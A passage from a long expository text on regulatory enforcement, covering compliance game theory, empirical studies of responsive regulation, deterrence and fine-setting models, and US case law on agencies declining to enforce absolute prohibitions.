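The numerator is what the firm gains by evading now. The denominator is the difference in payoff between evading a lenient agency and evading a strict one. With the numbers in the table, w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If w is 0.8, complying is worth 15 and evading only 9. If w is 0.3, complying is worth about 4.3 and evading about 5.4, so the firm evades.

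#### Few meetings, little cooperation

The weight w depends on how much the firm discounts future money and how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz took a 20% cost of capital as typical of an industrial company, which gives a weight of about 0.8 if another round next year is certain. If the firm thinks the chance of another round is only 60%, w falls to 0.48 and the firm does better by evading. For a firm about to close, w is zero. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once, though they doubt that the state can afford to punish every minor offender of this kind.

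Long gaps between visits have a similar effect. The agency with ten inspectors and 900 sites visited each plating works about once every four years. If a round lasts from one visit to the next, the weight is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41, which is too low even if the manager is certain the inspector will return. A visit every three years would give 0.51, which is barely enough. An agency with too few inspectors therefore can't rely on this mechanism, however severe the top sanction in its statute.

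#### The price of forgiveness

The agency in that calculation never forgives, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a forgiving strategy, "tit for tat", in which the agency starts out lenient and then copies the firm's previous move. This strategy did well in computer tournaments run by political scientist Robert Axelrod. But forgiveness also lets the firm evade in one round, comply in the next to be forgiven, and then evade again. Scholz shows that steady compliance beats this alternation only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the numbers in the table.

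A firm with a weight of 0.6 would thus obey an unforgiving agency but alternate between evading and complying under a forgiving one. Forgiveness may still be worthwhile, because a firm that makes one honest mistake under an unforgiving agency has no reason to comply again, and the two sides spend the rest of the game in court.

### What happened when researchers looked

Responsive regulation theory predicts that inspectors will match their response to a firm's conduct and that firms will notice and adjust. Researchers in Australia and the Netherlands have tested both predictions, with discouraging results.

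In the Australian study, *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker compared tit for tat with a "restorative justice" version of the theory, which relies more on dialogue and repairing the harm. They used a postal survey that 999 large businesses answered in 2004 and 2005. In it, firms described how they and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had reacted to each other during an investigation.

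They found little evidence that regulators were using tit for tat. Where regulators did use it, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite had expected tit for tat to change both, by making evasion unprofitable and by encouraging managers to think of themselves as law-abiding.

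Another analysis of the survey gave the theory more support. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, divided the businesses into those that found the ACCC threatening, those that found it unthreatening, and those that found it both strong and fair. Only a minority were in the last group, but they had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Even so, a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. Causation may also run the other way, since a well-run company that has had little trouble with the ACCC can easily think it fair.

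#### Dutch food inspectors

The Dutch food safety authority had officially adopted responsive regulation, so studying its inspectors was a good way to test whether people can follow it. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk observed and interviewed the inspectors and surveyed the businesses they visited. A Dutch article whose title means roughly "fish just smells like that" describes the first half of the study, by the end of which van Wijk had accompanied 17 inspectors to 106 businesses.

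Inspectors disagreed about the businesses they dealt with. Eight of the 17 thought that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, and four thought the opposite. Mascini and van Wijk (2008) report in *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* that when 23 inspectors from two teams considered the same written cases, they proposed 11 different responses to one of them, ranging from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. Across all the cases, one team proposed a fine 86% of the time and the other 26%.

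The teams also differed in the field. At a summer festival, the stricter team repeatedly fined food sellers on one side of the grounds, while the milder team advised those on the other. The stricter team also treated Peking duck as perishable and insisted on proper storage, but the milder team would not act against restaurants that left it unrefrigerated. One Chinese restaurant owner had learned to ask inspectors at the door which team they came from.

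Inspectors could not always respond as they wanted. Some felt obliged to impose a fine they thought would backfire. Others wanted to fine a business but expected the office that handled fines to reject the case for lack of evidence. Language was the biggest obstacle. One restaurant owner, fined for harmful substances in his frying oil, thought the offence was overheating it, and the inspector spent half an hour trying to explain.

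Mascini and van Wijk's English account of the research, *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009), adds that businesses tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. This is a serious problem for tit for tat, because Scholz's model assumes that each side knows what the other has done by the end of each round. Suppose the firm and the agency both play tit for tat, and the firm mistakes one friendly visit for a hostile one. In the next round, the firm retaliates by evading while the agency is still lenient. In the round after that, the agency punishes the firm, which has gone back to complying. They keep alternating between these two outcomes, and the firm's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

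The inspectors' disagreements also weaken the threat, because a restaurant gains little by behaving well if its chance of a fine depends mainly on which team inspects it. The Dutch results also complicate the Australian ones. Nielsen and Parker relied on what firms perceived, so ACCC officials may have tried tit for tat more often than firms noticed, although a response that a firm does not notice cannot influence it.

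Braithwaite is more optimistic about the evidence. His web page *Responsive regulation* lists several studies that he thinks show the approach works. One is a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, which found that a mixture of interventions did more than any single kind. That is a good reason to have several levels in a pyramid, but it is much less help in deciding when to move from one level to the next, which the Dutch inspectors could not agree on.

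### Two objections

#### The compliance trap

Christine Parker, who worked on the Australian survey, had described another difficulty in 2006, which she called the compliance trap. Agencies often can't impose fines large enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law. A responsive regulator compensates by using publicity and disapproval to persuade managers that the violation was morally wrong. This works if the public and politicians agree. If they don't, managers think the agency is stigmatising them unfairly and lobby to weaken it. If the agency drops the moral message to protect itself, its fines alone are too small to deter violations.

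Her example was the ACCC's campaign against cartels. Allan Fels, who chaired the agency from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively because he thought firms needed to fear the agency and voters needed to support it. Business leaders and their lawyers complained of "trial by media", and his successor, Graeme Samuel, promised on his first day that there would be none.

An agency can reduce the danger by first using a severe sanction in a case with strong public support, but it can't create that support alone. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) similarly proposes that the strategy's success depends on how well regulators can align law with morality. A popular absolute prohibition may make this easier, though probably not enough for the agency to close the plating works over a trace amount.

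#### Several goals and few inspectors

Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really responsive regulation* that regulators have to respond to much more than how a firm behaved after the last sanction. Regulators must also consider the firm's way of thinking, the institutions around the agency, how different regulatory tools interact, the performance of the whole system, and changes in any of these. An agency may have several goals that call for different responses to the same firm, or it may lack the staff to escalate. Other agencies may also regulate the firm and send it different signals. One department Baldwin and Black discuss deployed its staff and resources so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections.

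Follow-up visits could quickly exhaust the plating-works agency's staff. Visiting 900 sites once every four years takes 225 visits a year. If half of those visits find a violation, and each violation needs two follow-up visits before the agency can decide whether to escalate, the follow-ups take another 225. The agency would have to double its inspections or give up half of its first visits, and giving up first visits would lead more firms to expect never to see an inspector.

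On resources, defenders of the pyramid can fairly reply that any strategy needs follow-up visits, and that one starting with prosecution also needs lawyers. Unions and public-interest groups can also do some of the monitoring. On conflicting goals, Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that they never offered a universal procedure. They describe responsiveness as an attitude and say that the best strategy depends on the setting.

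That reply makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on using the wrong strategy for the setting. Mascini and van Wijk note that Ayres and Braithwaite do not regard it as a theory that yields definite hypotheses. Baldwin and Black's alternative has a drawback too, because when an agency weighs half a dozen considerations, a manager is much less able to predict what it will do and an inspector is less able to explain those considerations to him. Scholz valued tit for tat partly because a firm can easily recognise the strategy and work out that it will not gain by evasion.

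### American mines and the unused top

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 gave US inspectors something close to a pyramid. They could cite a mine for a violation, which led to a fine, and in more serious cases order miners out of the affected area. The sanctions near the top were for repeat offenders. If a mine had a "pattern of violations" that could contribute significantly to a hazard, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) was to notify its operator. If an inspector found another such violation within 90 days, he had to order miners out of the area until the operator fixed it. Each further serious violation would bring another order, until an inspection of the whole mine found none. Operators had good reason to fear the notice, because every order could stop production.

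MSHA hardly used this power for more than three decades. In April 2010 an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine with a long record of serious violations, killed 29 miners. Later that year the Labor Department's inspector general reported that the agency had never successfully used its authority over patterns of violations.

The statute provided that an operator with a pattern of violations "shall" receive notice, but it let MSHA define a pattern. Under the agency's rules, only violations that had become final counted, so an operator could delay the notice by contesting citations. MSHA also sent a preliminary letter warning that a pattern might exist, and it took no further action if the mine's record then improved enough. Upper Big Branch received such a letter in 2007 and improved enough to avoid the notice.

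The preliminary letter resembled Ayres and Braithwaite's approach in that it warned the operator and then rewarded improvement. But an operator could also benefit from it by improving for a few months and then relapsing, like the firm in Scholz's game that alternates between complying and evading. In 2013 MSHA abolished both the preliminary letter and the requirement that violations be final.

The case shows that an agency's rare use of its strongest power gives little assurance that its enforcement is working. Before 2010, an observer could have read MSHA's record as that of a benign big gun. The case does not refute the theory, which requires managers to believe that the agency will use its top sanction, and it does not prove that a pattern notice would have prevented the explosion.

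### When the first violation cannot be undone

The pyramid is hard to reconcile with any absolute prohibition, because escalation depends more on a lack of cooperation than on the violation itself. If the plating works keeps installing better filters, a responsive regulator has little reason to leave the base of the pyramid, even though the trace of compound X is still illegal. Softening the prohibition in this way is part of the pyramid's design. It may lead to less pollution over ten years than immediate prosecution would, but the statute did not direct officials to make that comparison.

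An absolute prohibition also leaves the agency with less to offer firms that cooperate. In Scholz's model, much of the reward for cooperation comes from letting a firm replace a required method with a cheaper one. In one of his examples, the firm cooperates only if it places a weight of at least 0.67 on the future. If the agency allows substitutions that cut the cooperative firm's costs by 10%, a weight of 0.23 is enough. If the annual cost of cooperating instead rises by $150 from $9,400, the firm needs a weight of 0.92, and if it rises by $400, cooperating costs as much as being punished. A ban on any amount is about as demanding as a standard can be, and it allows no cheaper substitute for obeying. The agency can still offer fewer visits and lower penalties, but for many firms that may not be enough.

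Timing is a more serious problem if the harm is permanent. Scholz counts it as a strength of tit for tat that a persistent evader can exploit the agency's leniency only once. That is tolerable for a small spill. Suppose 100 firms are subject to a ban and, as Bowles guessed, five try to evade it. If each causes $10,000 of damage before the agency reacts, the total is $50,000, which may be less than the cost of treating all 100 as suspects. But if one discharge would kill the last population of a fish, the agency would react too late. A harsher top sanction cannot solve this either, since it deters only firms that expect to survive and care about the penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some organisations are irrational, and say the law needs sanctions that disable such firms instead of merely deterring them.

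Baldwin and Black think that an agency dealing with potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. This is sensible once the agency knows of a problem. But if the first report of a problem can close a plant, the safety director has less reason to tell the inspector about it privately.

It is better to use the pyramid earlier, on the conduct that makes the forbidden event possible. A mine explosion, for example, is irreversible, but gas or coal dust must build up first, and inspectors can measure both. They can begin with advice about a badly ventilated tunnel and escalate if the operator does nothing, before anyone is killed. Automatic punishment can then apply to the catastrophe itself, or to the last step before it. Endangered species consultations work on a similar principle, because officials examine a dam before its reservoir fills.

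Responsive regulation requires warning signs that inspectors can see and an agency willing to escalate in response. There were plenty of visible warning signs at the Upper Big Branch mine before the explosion. Where there are none, persuasion after the fact is useless, and the law has to require permission before the activity starts, as it does for new aircraft types. The regulator then has to decide what evidence would justify approval, without seeing how the firm responds to a first minor violation.

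## Deciding how heavy the penalty should be

Once an agency has decided to fine a firm, it still has to choose an amount. An official can soften an absolute prohibition, without denying that the firm broke it, by setting the fine so low that breaking the rule is cheaper than obeying it. Other firms will notice, because they can compare the fine with what compliance would cost them.

### How large a fine would have to be

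Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. On that assumption, a firm that counts only money complies when

chance of punishment × penalty > cost of complying.

If compliance costs $1 million and the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty has to be more than $20 million to deter a violation. The plating works also had a 5% chance of a fine in any year, but officials could demand at most $3 million ($25,000 a day for 120 days), so the expected fine was at most $150,000. The average fine was only a tenth of the maximum, so the works could expect to lose $15,000. A manager who thought only about money would not pay more than that to run a filter for the year.

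Officials can make violations less profitable by raising either the penalty or the chance of punishment. Becker pointed out that raising the penalty is cheaper, because inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the firm to the public. If firms care only about the average outcome, a 5% chance of losing $20 million deters them as much as a 50% chance of losing $2 million, and the agency has to catch only a tenth as many violators. Becker saw reasons not to take this reasoning as far as enormous fines and almost no inspectors. People with experience of the courts often say that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and he showed that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. He also mentioned that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments were very severe.

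Becker wanted to minimise the total cost of crime, including the cost of preventing it, which usually means leaving some crime unprevented. Suppose a discharge does $100,000 of damage and the chance of a fine is 5%. A fine of $2 million makes the expected penalty equal to the damage, but a plant that saves $150,000 by discharging will still discharge. Many economists would accept this because the plant saves more than the damage costs. Davidson, Martin and Wilson go further in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (2012). In their model, deterring one more violator is worthwhile only if the damage that violator does exceeds the expected fine plus the cost of the extra enforcement.

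A legislature that bans the discharge absolutely has rejected this kind of calculation. The fine then has to exceed the plant's savings divided by the chance of punishment, which is $3 million in this example. To set the fine, officials need to know how much the plant saved as well as how much damage it did.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

American fines seldom come close to meeting Becker's condition. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, the EPA made 19,000 inspections in the 2011 fiscal year, and companies paid $168 million in fines. Enforcement actions also required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control, more than a hundred times as much. For most of these companies, the remedy must have cost far more than the fine.

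*Regulatory Dealing* summarizes a puzzle that the economist Winston Harrington set out to explain in 1988. The EPA rarely pursued the violators it observed, and the penalties for those it did pursue were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely and punishes lightly, and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. Firms move into the target group when they fail an inspection and can return to the ordinary group by passing one.

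Suppose compliance costs a plant $10,000 a year. An ordinary plant has a one in ten chance of being inspected, and the only consequence of failing is a move to the target group. A targeted plant has a one in two chance of being inspected and pays $12,000 if it fails. Its expected fine for not complying is therefore $6,000, so a manager who looked only one year ahead would not comply even in the target group. But a targeted plant that complies also has a one in two chance of returning to the ordinary group.

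Let D be the extra amount that a targeted plant can expect to spend, from now on, compared with an ordinary one. This year it spends $10,000 more, because it complies and the ordinary plant does not. The difference continues next year unless an inspector clears the targeted plant (a chance of 0.5) or catches the ordinary one (a chance of 0.1). If the manager gives next year a weight of 0.8,

D = 10,000 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) × D,

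which makes D about $14,700. Complying gives the plant a 0.5 chance of saving that amount from next year, worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $14,700, or about $5,900. Adding the $6,000 expected fine that it avoids gives $11,900, which is more than compliance costs.

The agency in this example never collects a fine, and it inspects each plant only once every six years on average. If it made the same number of inspections at random and fined every violator it found $12,000, the expected fine would be $2,000 and no plant would comply. But only a sixth of the plants comply at any time under the agency's scheme, which is a serious drawback when the ban is absolute. The rest break the law until an inspector finds them, because the agency saves its penalties for plants it has already caught once.

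Managers may not calculate like this. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, apparently because people don't always work out their best strategy.

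### Escalation in American air pollution enforcement

The EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act resembles Harrington's scheme. The agency can designate a plant with repeated or especially serious violations as a "high priority violator", which leads to more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. The plant keeps this status until it has resolved every outstanding violation.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this achieves. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues describes their data, which cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013:

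| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection each quarter | Average fine each quarter | Chance of a new violation each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

The average fines look small because most plants paid nothing in most quarters.

In 2011 a worker at a Texas refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release the next year, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

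Plants with worse violations would pay more under almost any system, so the table does not show that escalation works. Blundell and colleagues therefore modelled how each plant decides when to invest in pollution control, and inferred its costs from its behaviour. If a plant invests as soon as expected fines rise slightly, for example, investment must be cheap for it. In the simplest version of their model, investing costs a plant the equivalent of $480,000 in fines. Each quarter as a high priority violator costs it the equivalent of another $10,900 fine, on top of the actual inspections and fines, perhaps because the status damages its reputation.

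Comparing these estimates with survey data on what plants spend on pollution equipment suggests that a dollar of fines may cost a plant close to three dollars, since a fine can also involve legal work and bad publicity. This may be another reason firms comply more than Becker's condition predicts.

The researchers then simulated a system without escalation, in which all violators in similar circumstances paid the same fine whatever their status. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage constant, total fines would have to rise by 519%.

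These large effects depend on cleanup being much harder for some plants than for others. Escalation lets an agency deal with both kinds without knowing which is which, because plants with low costs invest while they are regular violators and the others invest when their fines rise. In the 2019 draft, removing escalation raised damage by 167% when the model allowed costs to vary between plants, but by only about 21% when every plant had the same costs. The version with varied costs is more realistic and better predicted how often plants invested again. Even so, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

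In the simulation in Blundell and colleagues' draft, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Their evidence comes mostly from qualified duties, because the rules in question generally require the best available control technology. A regulator can reasonably go easy on a plant that falls short of that standard once, but a low fine is harder to justify for a first violation of an absolute ban.

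### What one fine does to other firms

A fine can also deter firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution violations at American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. An additional inspection did little by comparison, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

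An earlier draft, Shimshack and Ward (2002), attributes the effect on other mills to the regulator's reputation. When a regulator fines one mill, managers elsewhere conclude that it is more willing to impose fines than they had thought. If nine of a state's 30 mills are in violation and that number falls by two-thirds, three remain in violation, and at least five of the six that improved did so without paying a fine.

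In the earlier example, a prosecution had to frighten 19 other plants into complying to match 40 warning letters, and a pulp mill's fine might not do that. But if letters with no fine behind them achieve nothing, getting six mills to comply is well worth 20 days' work. The result may not apply to every industry, because pulp mills are large and probably follow each other's troubles closely. Their managers would also surely learn less from a tenth fine in the same year than from the first.

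Regulators in many fields punish frequent violators most heavily. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that this fits common ideas of fairness, but that neither research nor practice clearly shows how a regulator with limited resources should balance sanctions between frequent and infrequent violators. Some frequent violators may find compliance so expensive that another fine would not deter them. If so, the regulator could prevent more violations by fining a firm that rarely offends.

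That would not contradict the findings on escalation. Blundell and colleagues asked what would happen if the EPA stopped escalating altogether, not where one more sanction would do the most good. An agency may need heavier penalties for repeat offenders, but the small benefit from doubling the highest air pollution fines suggests that, once those penalties are in place, it could gain more by punishing other firms. Still, a count of violations can mislead if frequent violators also do more damage per violation.

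Reviews of the research broadly agree that enforcement works. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, found that it significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The difference matters because firms can improve their record without becoming cleaner, for instance by polluting on days when nobody is measuring. A later review, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, also draws on studies of taxation and safety. It finds that inspections and sanctions have important deterrent effects, but that deterrence cannot explain everything firms do.

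*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in Fresno, California, that compared the effects of the chance of punishment and its size. Households were randomly assigned to different fines for breaking water conservation rules, and to enforcement by either inspectors or smart meters. The meters raised the punishment rate from 0.1% to 14% and reduced violations by 17%, while higher fines had little effect. The meters also increased customer complaints by 1,102%, and the city abandoned them. Households may respond differently from factories, but the experiment shows that a high chance of punishment can be politically hard to sustain even when each fine is modest.

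### Why similar violations lead to different fines

Some firms pay very different penalties for similar violations. The officials who set the penalties may know something useful about each firm, or they may be arbitrary or captured. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, tried to distinguish these explanations in California, which had begun to enforce its water pollution rules more strictly. They focused on wastewater treatment plants, which they say accounted for 73% of violations.

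Kang and Silveira used the change in strictness to estimate both what compliance cost each plant and how much regulators cared about enforcing the rules against it. Most of the variation in penalties came from differences in compliance costs, not from regulators' preferences. In an early draft, they estimated that the disparities would shrink by at most 15% if regulators had the same preferences towards every plant. According to the published version, banning regulators from tailoring penalties to individual plants would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance at some plants.

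California's unequal fines therefore look more like the result of expertise than of favouritism, but they may still be unfair. The EPA's policy on air pollution penalties, as Blundell and colleagues describe it, allows officials to consider a plant's ability to pay but not to vary enforcement according to their estimate of its compliance costs. Under the policy, they should also treat "similarly-situated violators" alike. This consistency has a drawback if Kang and Silveira are right, but a firm fined more than its neighbour for the same discharge will want a better reason than the regulator's estimate of its costs.

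Tailored fines let officials consider compliance costs when they set the penalty, even though the legislature excluded those costs when it wrote the absolute prohibition. Raising the fine for a plant that would otherwise save money by violating the ban makes the ban more effective, but lowering it because compliance is expensive gives the plant an exemption that the statute does not allow.

Some disparities come from different legal maximums rather than from expertise. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, points out that before the EPA lets a state enforce federal law, it generally requires that the state be able to fine violators at least $5,000 a day. The federal maximum is much higher and rises with inflation, but most states don't adjust theirs. The same discharge can therefore cost a firm much more if the federal government brings the case.

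### Penalties too severe to impose

Becker's condition suggests that a legislature can compensate for a low chance of punishment by raising the penalty. Andreoni argued in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that this can backfire, because a higher penalty lowers the chance of conviction.

His argument concerns courts that must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who is not certain risks convicting an innocent defendant, and that mistake is worse if the penalty is heavier. Suppose she values convicting a guilty firm at 10 and thinks that convicting an innocent one does harm equal to the penalty. If q is the probability that the firm is guilty, she convicts when

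q × 10 > (1 − q) × penalty.

She needs to be more than 50% sure to convict when the penalty is 10, but more than 83% sure when it is 50, so she acquits some firms that she would have convicted at the lower penalty.

A harsher penalty can deter much less if violators receive it less often. Suppose violators receive a penalty of 10 half the time, but a penalty of 50 only one time in twenty. The expected penalty is 10 × 1/2, or 5, in the milder system and 50 × 1/20, or 2.5, in the harsher one. A legislature that raised the penalty from 10 to 50 would therefore halve the law's deterrent effect. The harsher penalty would deter more only if violators received it more than one time in ten. Andreoni concluded that maximum penalties for every offence may encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the seriousness of the violation.

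Reasonable doubt is less of an obstacle to enforcing some absolute bans, because evidence such as a water sample may settle whether a firm broke the rule. But courts may think a penalty excessive even when they have no doubt about the facts. A 2018 article in the law and economics journal GJLE suggests that they might then acquit the defendant or convict them of a lesser crime. Becker noted that English law once prescribed death for fairly minor crimes, but that the authorities seldom executed people for them. Kuh's lesser charges against methadone patients in New York were also meant to avoid an excessive penalty.

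Agencies can also hold back before a case reaches court. Blundell and colleagues note that the EPA would lose political support if it drove plants out of business for small infractions. For British river officers, by contrast, the fines were too small to make prosecuting worth the trouble. An agency is probably most willing to use a penalty that is large enough to justify the work but not so large that it seems unjust.

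Very high penalties for small violations also give firms less reason to avoid large ones. If the fine is $20 million for releasing either a trace of compound X or a tankerful, a firm that has already released a trace can't reduce its fine by keeping the tankerful out of the river. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1994 that an agency may do better to punish small violations lightly, so that the penalty can rise steeply for worse ones. An agency can do this under a ban on "any amount" if the fine depends on the amount released.

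These arguments are mostly theoretical, and a legislature cannot use them to determine where a penalty becomes too severe. That point will differ between offences, because a court that would never close a plating works over a trace might readily close one after a deliberate mass poisoning.

### Bargaining below the maximum

A severe penalty can be useful even if courts never impose it, because an agency can use it to negotiate. A firm that fears a fine of 50 may agree to pay 8 and install a filter, whereas a firm that fears a fine of 10 may refuse and risk the fine. The enforcement pyramid depends on similar reasoning.

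But the threat still has to be believable. A firm with a one in twenty chance of paying 50 has an expected loss of 2.5, so if it cares only about the average outcome, it will pay no more than that to settle, plus the legal costs it would save. It would pay up to 5, plus legal costs, to avoid an even chance of paying 10. The severe maximum strengthens the agency's position only if courts are more willing to impose it than in this example, or if managers fear it more than its average cost would justify, as they might well do if a fine of 50 would bankrupt the company and leave them without jobs.

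How heavy the penalty should be depends a lot on whether a court must impose it in full. If the statute sets a maximum of 50, a judge who thinks that excessive can impose 10, so the legislature loses little by setting the maximum high. If the statute fixes the penalty at 50, the judge must either impose it or find some way to acquit. Legislators who distrust officials will be tempted to make the prohibition absolute and fix the penalty too, but officials and courts have most reason to evade that combination.

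*Regulatory Dealing* describes another kind of bargain, in which an agency tolerates violations in one place in return for compliance in another. Suppose a company has two plants, each with an expected fine of 3. Compliance would cost 10 at the old plant and 4 at the new one, so the company violates the rule at both. The agency offers to overlook violations at the old plant if the company complies at the new one. The company accepts because it pays 4 instead of an expected 6. Higher penalties give the agency more to offer. If compliance at the new plant cost 7, the company would reject the deal, but it would accept if the expected fine at each plant rose to 5.

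This explanation competes with Harrington's account of why the EPA rarely punished violators, and enforcement records could help decide between them. If Harrington is right, a plant that escapes punishment should get more inspections afterwards. If the agency is making deals, leniency at one plant should coincide with better compliance elsewhere, and a company with nothing to offer in return should get less leniency. In the air pollution data, violators do get more inspections, which supports Harrington's account but does not rule out deals.

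The agency can defend the bargain as a way to reduce pollution, because it leaves one clean plant and enforcing the law at each plant separately would leave none. The bargain is much harder to defend under a statute that forbids the discharge at both plants, especially to the people who live downstream of the old one.

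## Announcing that a prohibition will not be enforced, and what courts allow

A firm that gets a small fine or a private deal still risks penalties from a later official or for a later violation. A non-enforcement policy, an announced decision not to enforce a rule against a whole class of cases, removes that risk for every firm in the class. The plating works' expected fine of $15,000 a year for its trace of compound X was too small to make it run a filter. If the head of the agency announces that for three years it will not enforce the rule against any plating works below a stated level, the expected fine falls to zero, both for this firm and for cleaner competitors, who can now switch off their own filters.

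An announcement also gives opponents a document to challenge in court. Whether an American court will hear the challenge depends mainly on who is suing and on what the statute requires of officials, as opposed to firms.

### When courts will review a refusal to enforce

The leading case began with prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas who had been sentenced to die by lethal injection. They told the FDA that the drugs were not approved for that use, so supplying them broke the law against misbranded drugs. They asked the agency to add warnings, seize the drugs and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and said that in any case it usually acted on unapproved uses only in cases of serious danger to public health or blatant fraud.

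The Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a statute. The agency knows more than judges do about whether it would win a case and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. A refusal usually coerces nobody, and a firm that does face enforcement can challenge the agency in court. A refusal also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to charge a suspect, which courts have long left to the executive.

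The prisoners replied that the Act banned misbranding outright and provided that violators "shall be imprisoned ... or fined". The Supreme Court called the ban "simply irrelevant" to whether the FDA had to act, and refused to read the penalty clause as requiring a prosecution for every violation. An absolute prohibition on firms therefore does not by itself require officials to enforce it. A legislature that wants to require enforcement has to provide for that separately.

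Congress had limited this discretion for union elections. If a union member complained, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. Courts could review his refusal to sue because the statute specified when he had to act. The Supreme Court also left open whether courts could intervene if an agency wrongly believed that it lacked jurisdiction, or adopted a general policy so extreme as to be "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Justice William Brennan added other possible exceptions, including a refusal to enforce in return for a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption against reviewing refusals conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review them and uphold reasonable ones, including the refusal in this case.

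#### "Shall be refused admission"

Prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee later won a similar case because Congress had given officials a duty. In 2009 the last American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used in executions, stopped making it. Several states began buying it from a British wholesaler, whose supplier had not registered with the FDA. The FDA detained the first two shipments but released them when state officials explained what they were for. In 2011 the agency announced that it would no longer review such shipments.

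The statute on imports requires the FDA to request samples of drugs from unregistered factories, and says that a drug that appears to break the law "shall be refused admission". In *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration* (2013), the D.C. Circuit read both provisions as commands and held the FDA's policy unlawful. Congress had later added an exception for goods that an importer could bring into compliance, for instance by relabelling them. Congress would not have needed that exception if the FDA could already admit any goods it chose. The court concluded that the original wording allowed no exceptions, "no matter how sensible making a particular exception might be".

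The FDA objected that it could not act on every suspect item among 21 million import entries a year. The D.C. Circuit answered that the duty to take samples covered only drugs from unregistered factories. The FDA also said it needed to admit unapproved drugs during shortages, but its own report showed it had done so in only 5% of the shortages it studied, and it had other remedies.

The ruling was narrow. The FDA kept its discretion over drugs already in the country and some room to judge whether a given drug appeared unlawful. The judges also cancelled an order that would have made states hand over thiopental they already had, because the states had not been parties to the case. In 2019 the Justice Department advised that drugs intended for executions fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which would mean the command to refuse them never applies. The government thus reinterpreted the statute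 to restore an exception it could no longer make through enforcement discretion, much as the FDA had once tried to do with the words "induce cancer".

#### E-cigarettes

The Tobacco Control Act prohibits the sale of new tobacco products unless the FDA approves them. The FDA brought e-cigarettes under the Act in 2016, when many were already on sale. In August 2017 it issued guidance allowing manufacturers to keep selling them without applying for approval until 2021 or 2022. Some could then continue selling until the FDA decided on their applications, and the guidance set no deadline for those decisions.

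The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, calling the guidance an "express and deliberate abdication" of the FDA's responsibilities, as Courthouse News reported. The FDA replied that it was exercising ordinary enforcement discretion. In May 2019, Judge Paul Grimm disagreed, holding that the plain language of the Act kept these products off the market without approval and that the FDA had to require applications sooner, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings*. He cancelled the guidance because the agency had not first published a proposal and taken public comments, as he explained two months later in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland.

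Grimm then gave companies ten months to apply, and later extended the deadline because of the pandemic. Companies applied for millions of products, more than the FDA had the staff to review in the following year. Many unapproved e-cigarettes therefore stayed on sale even though the court had cancelled the FDA's policy of leniency.

#### Who may sue

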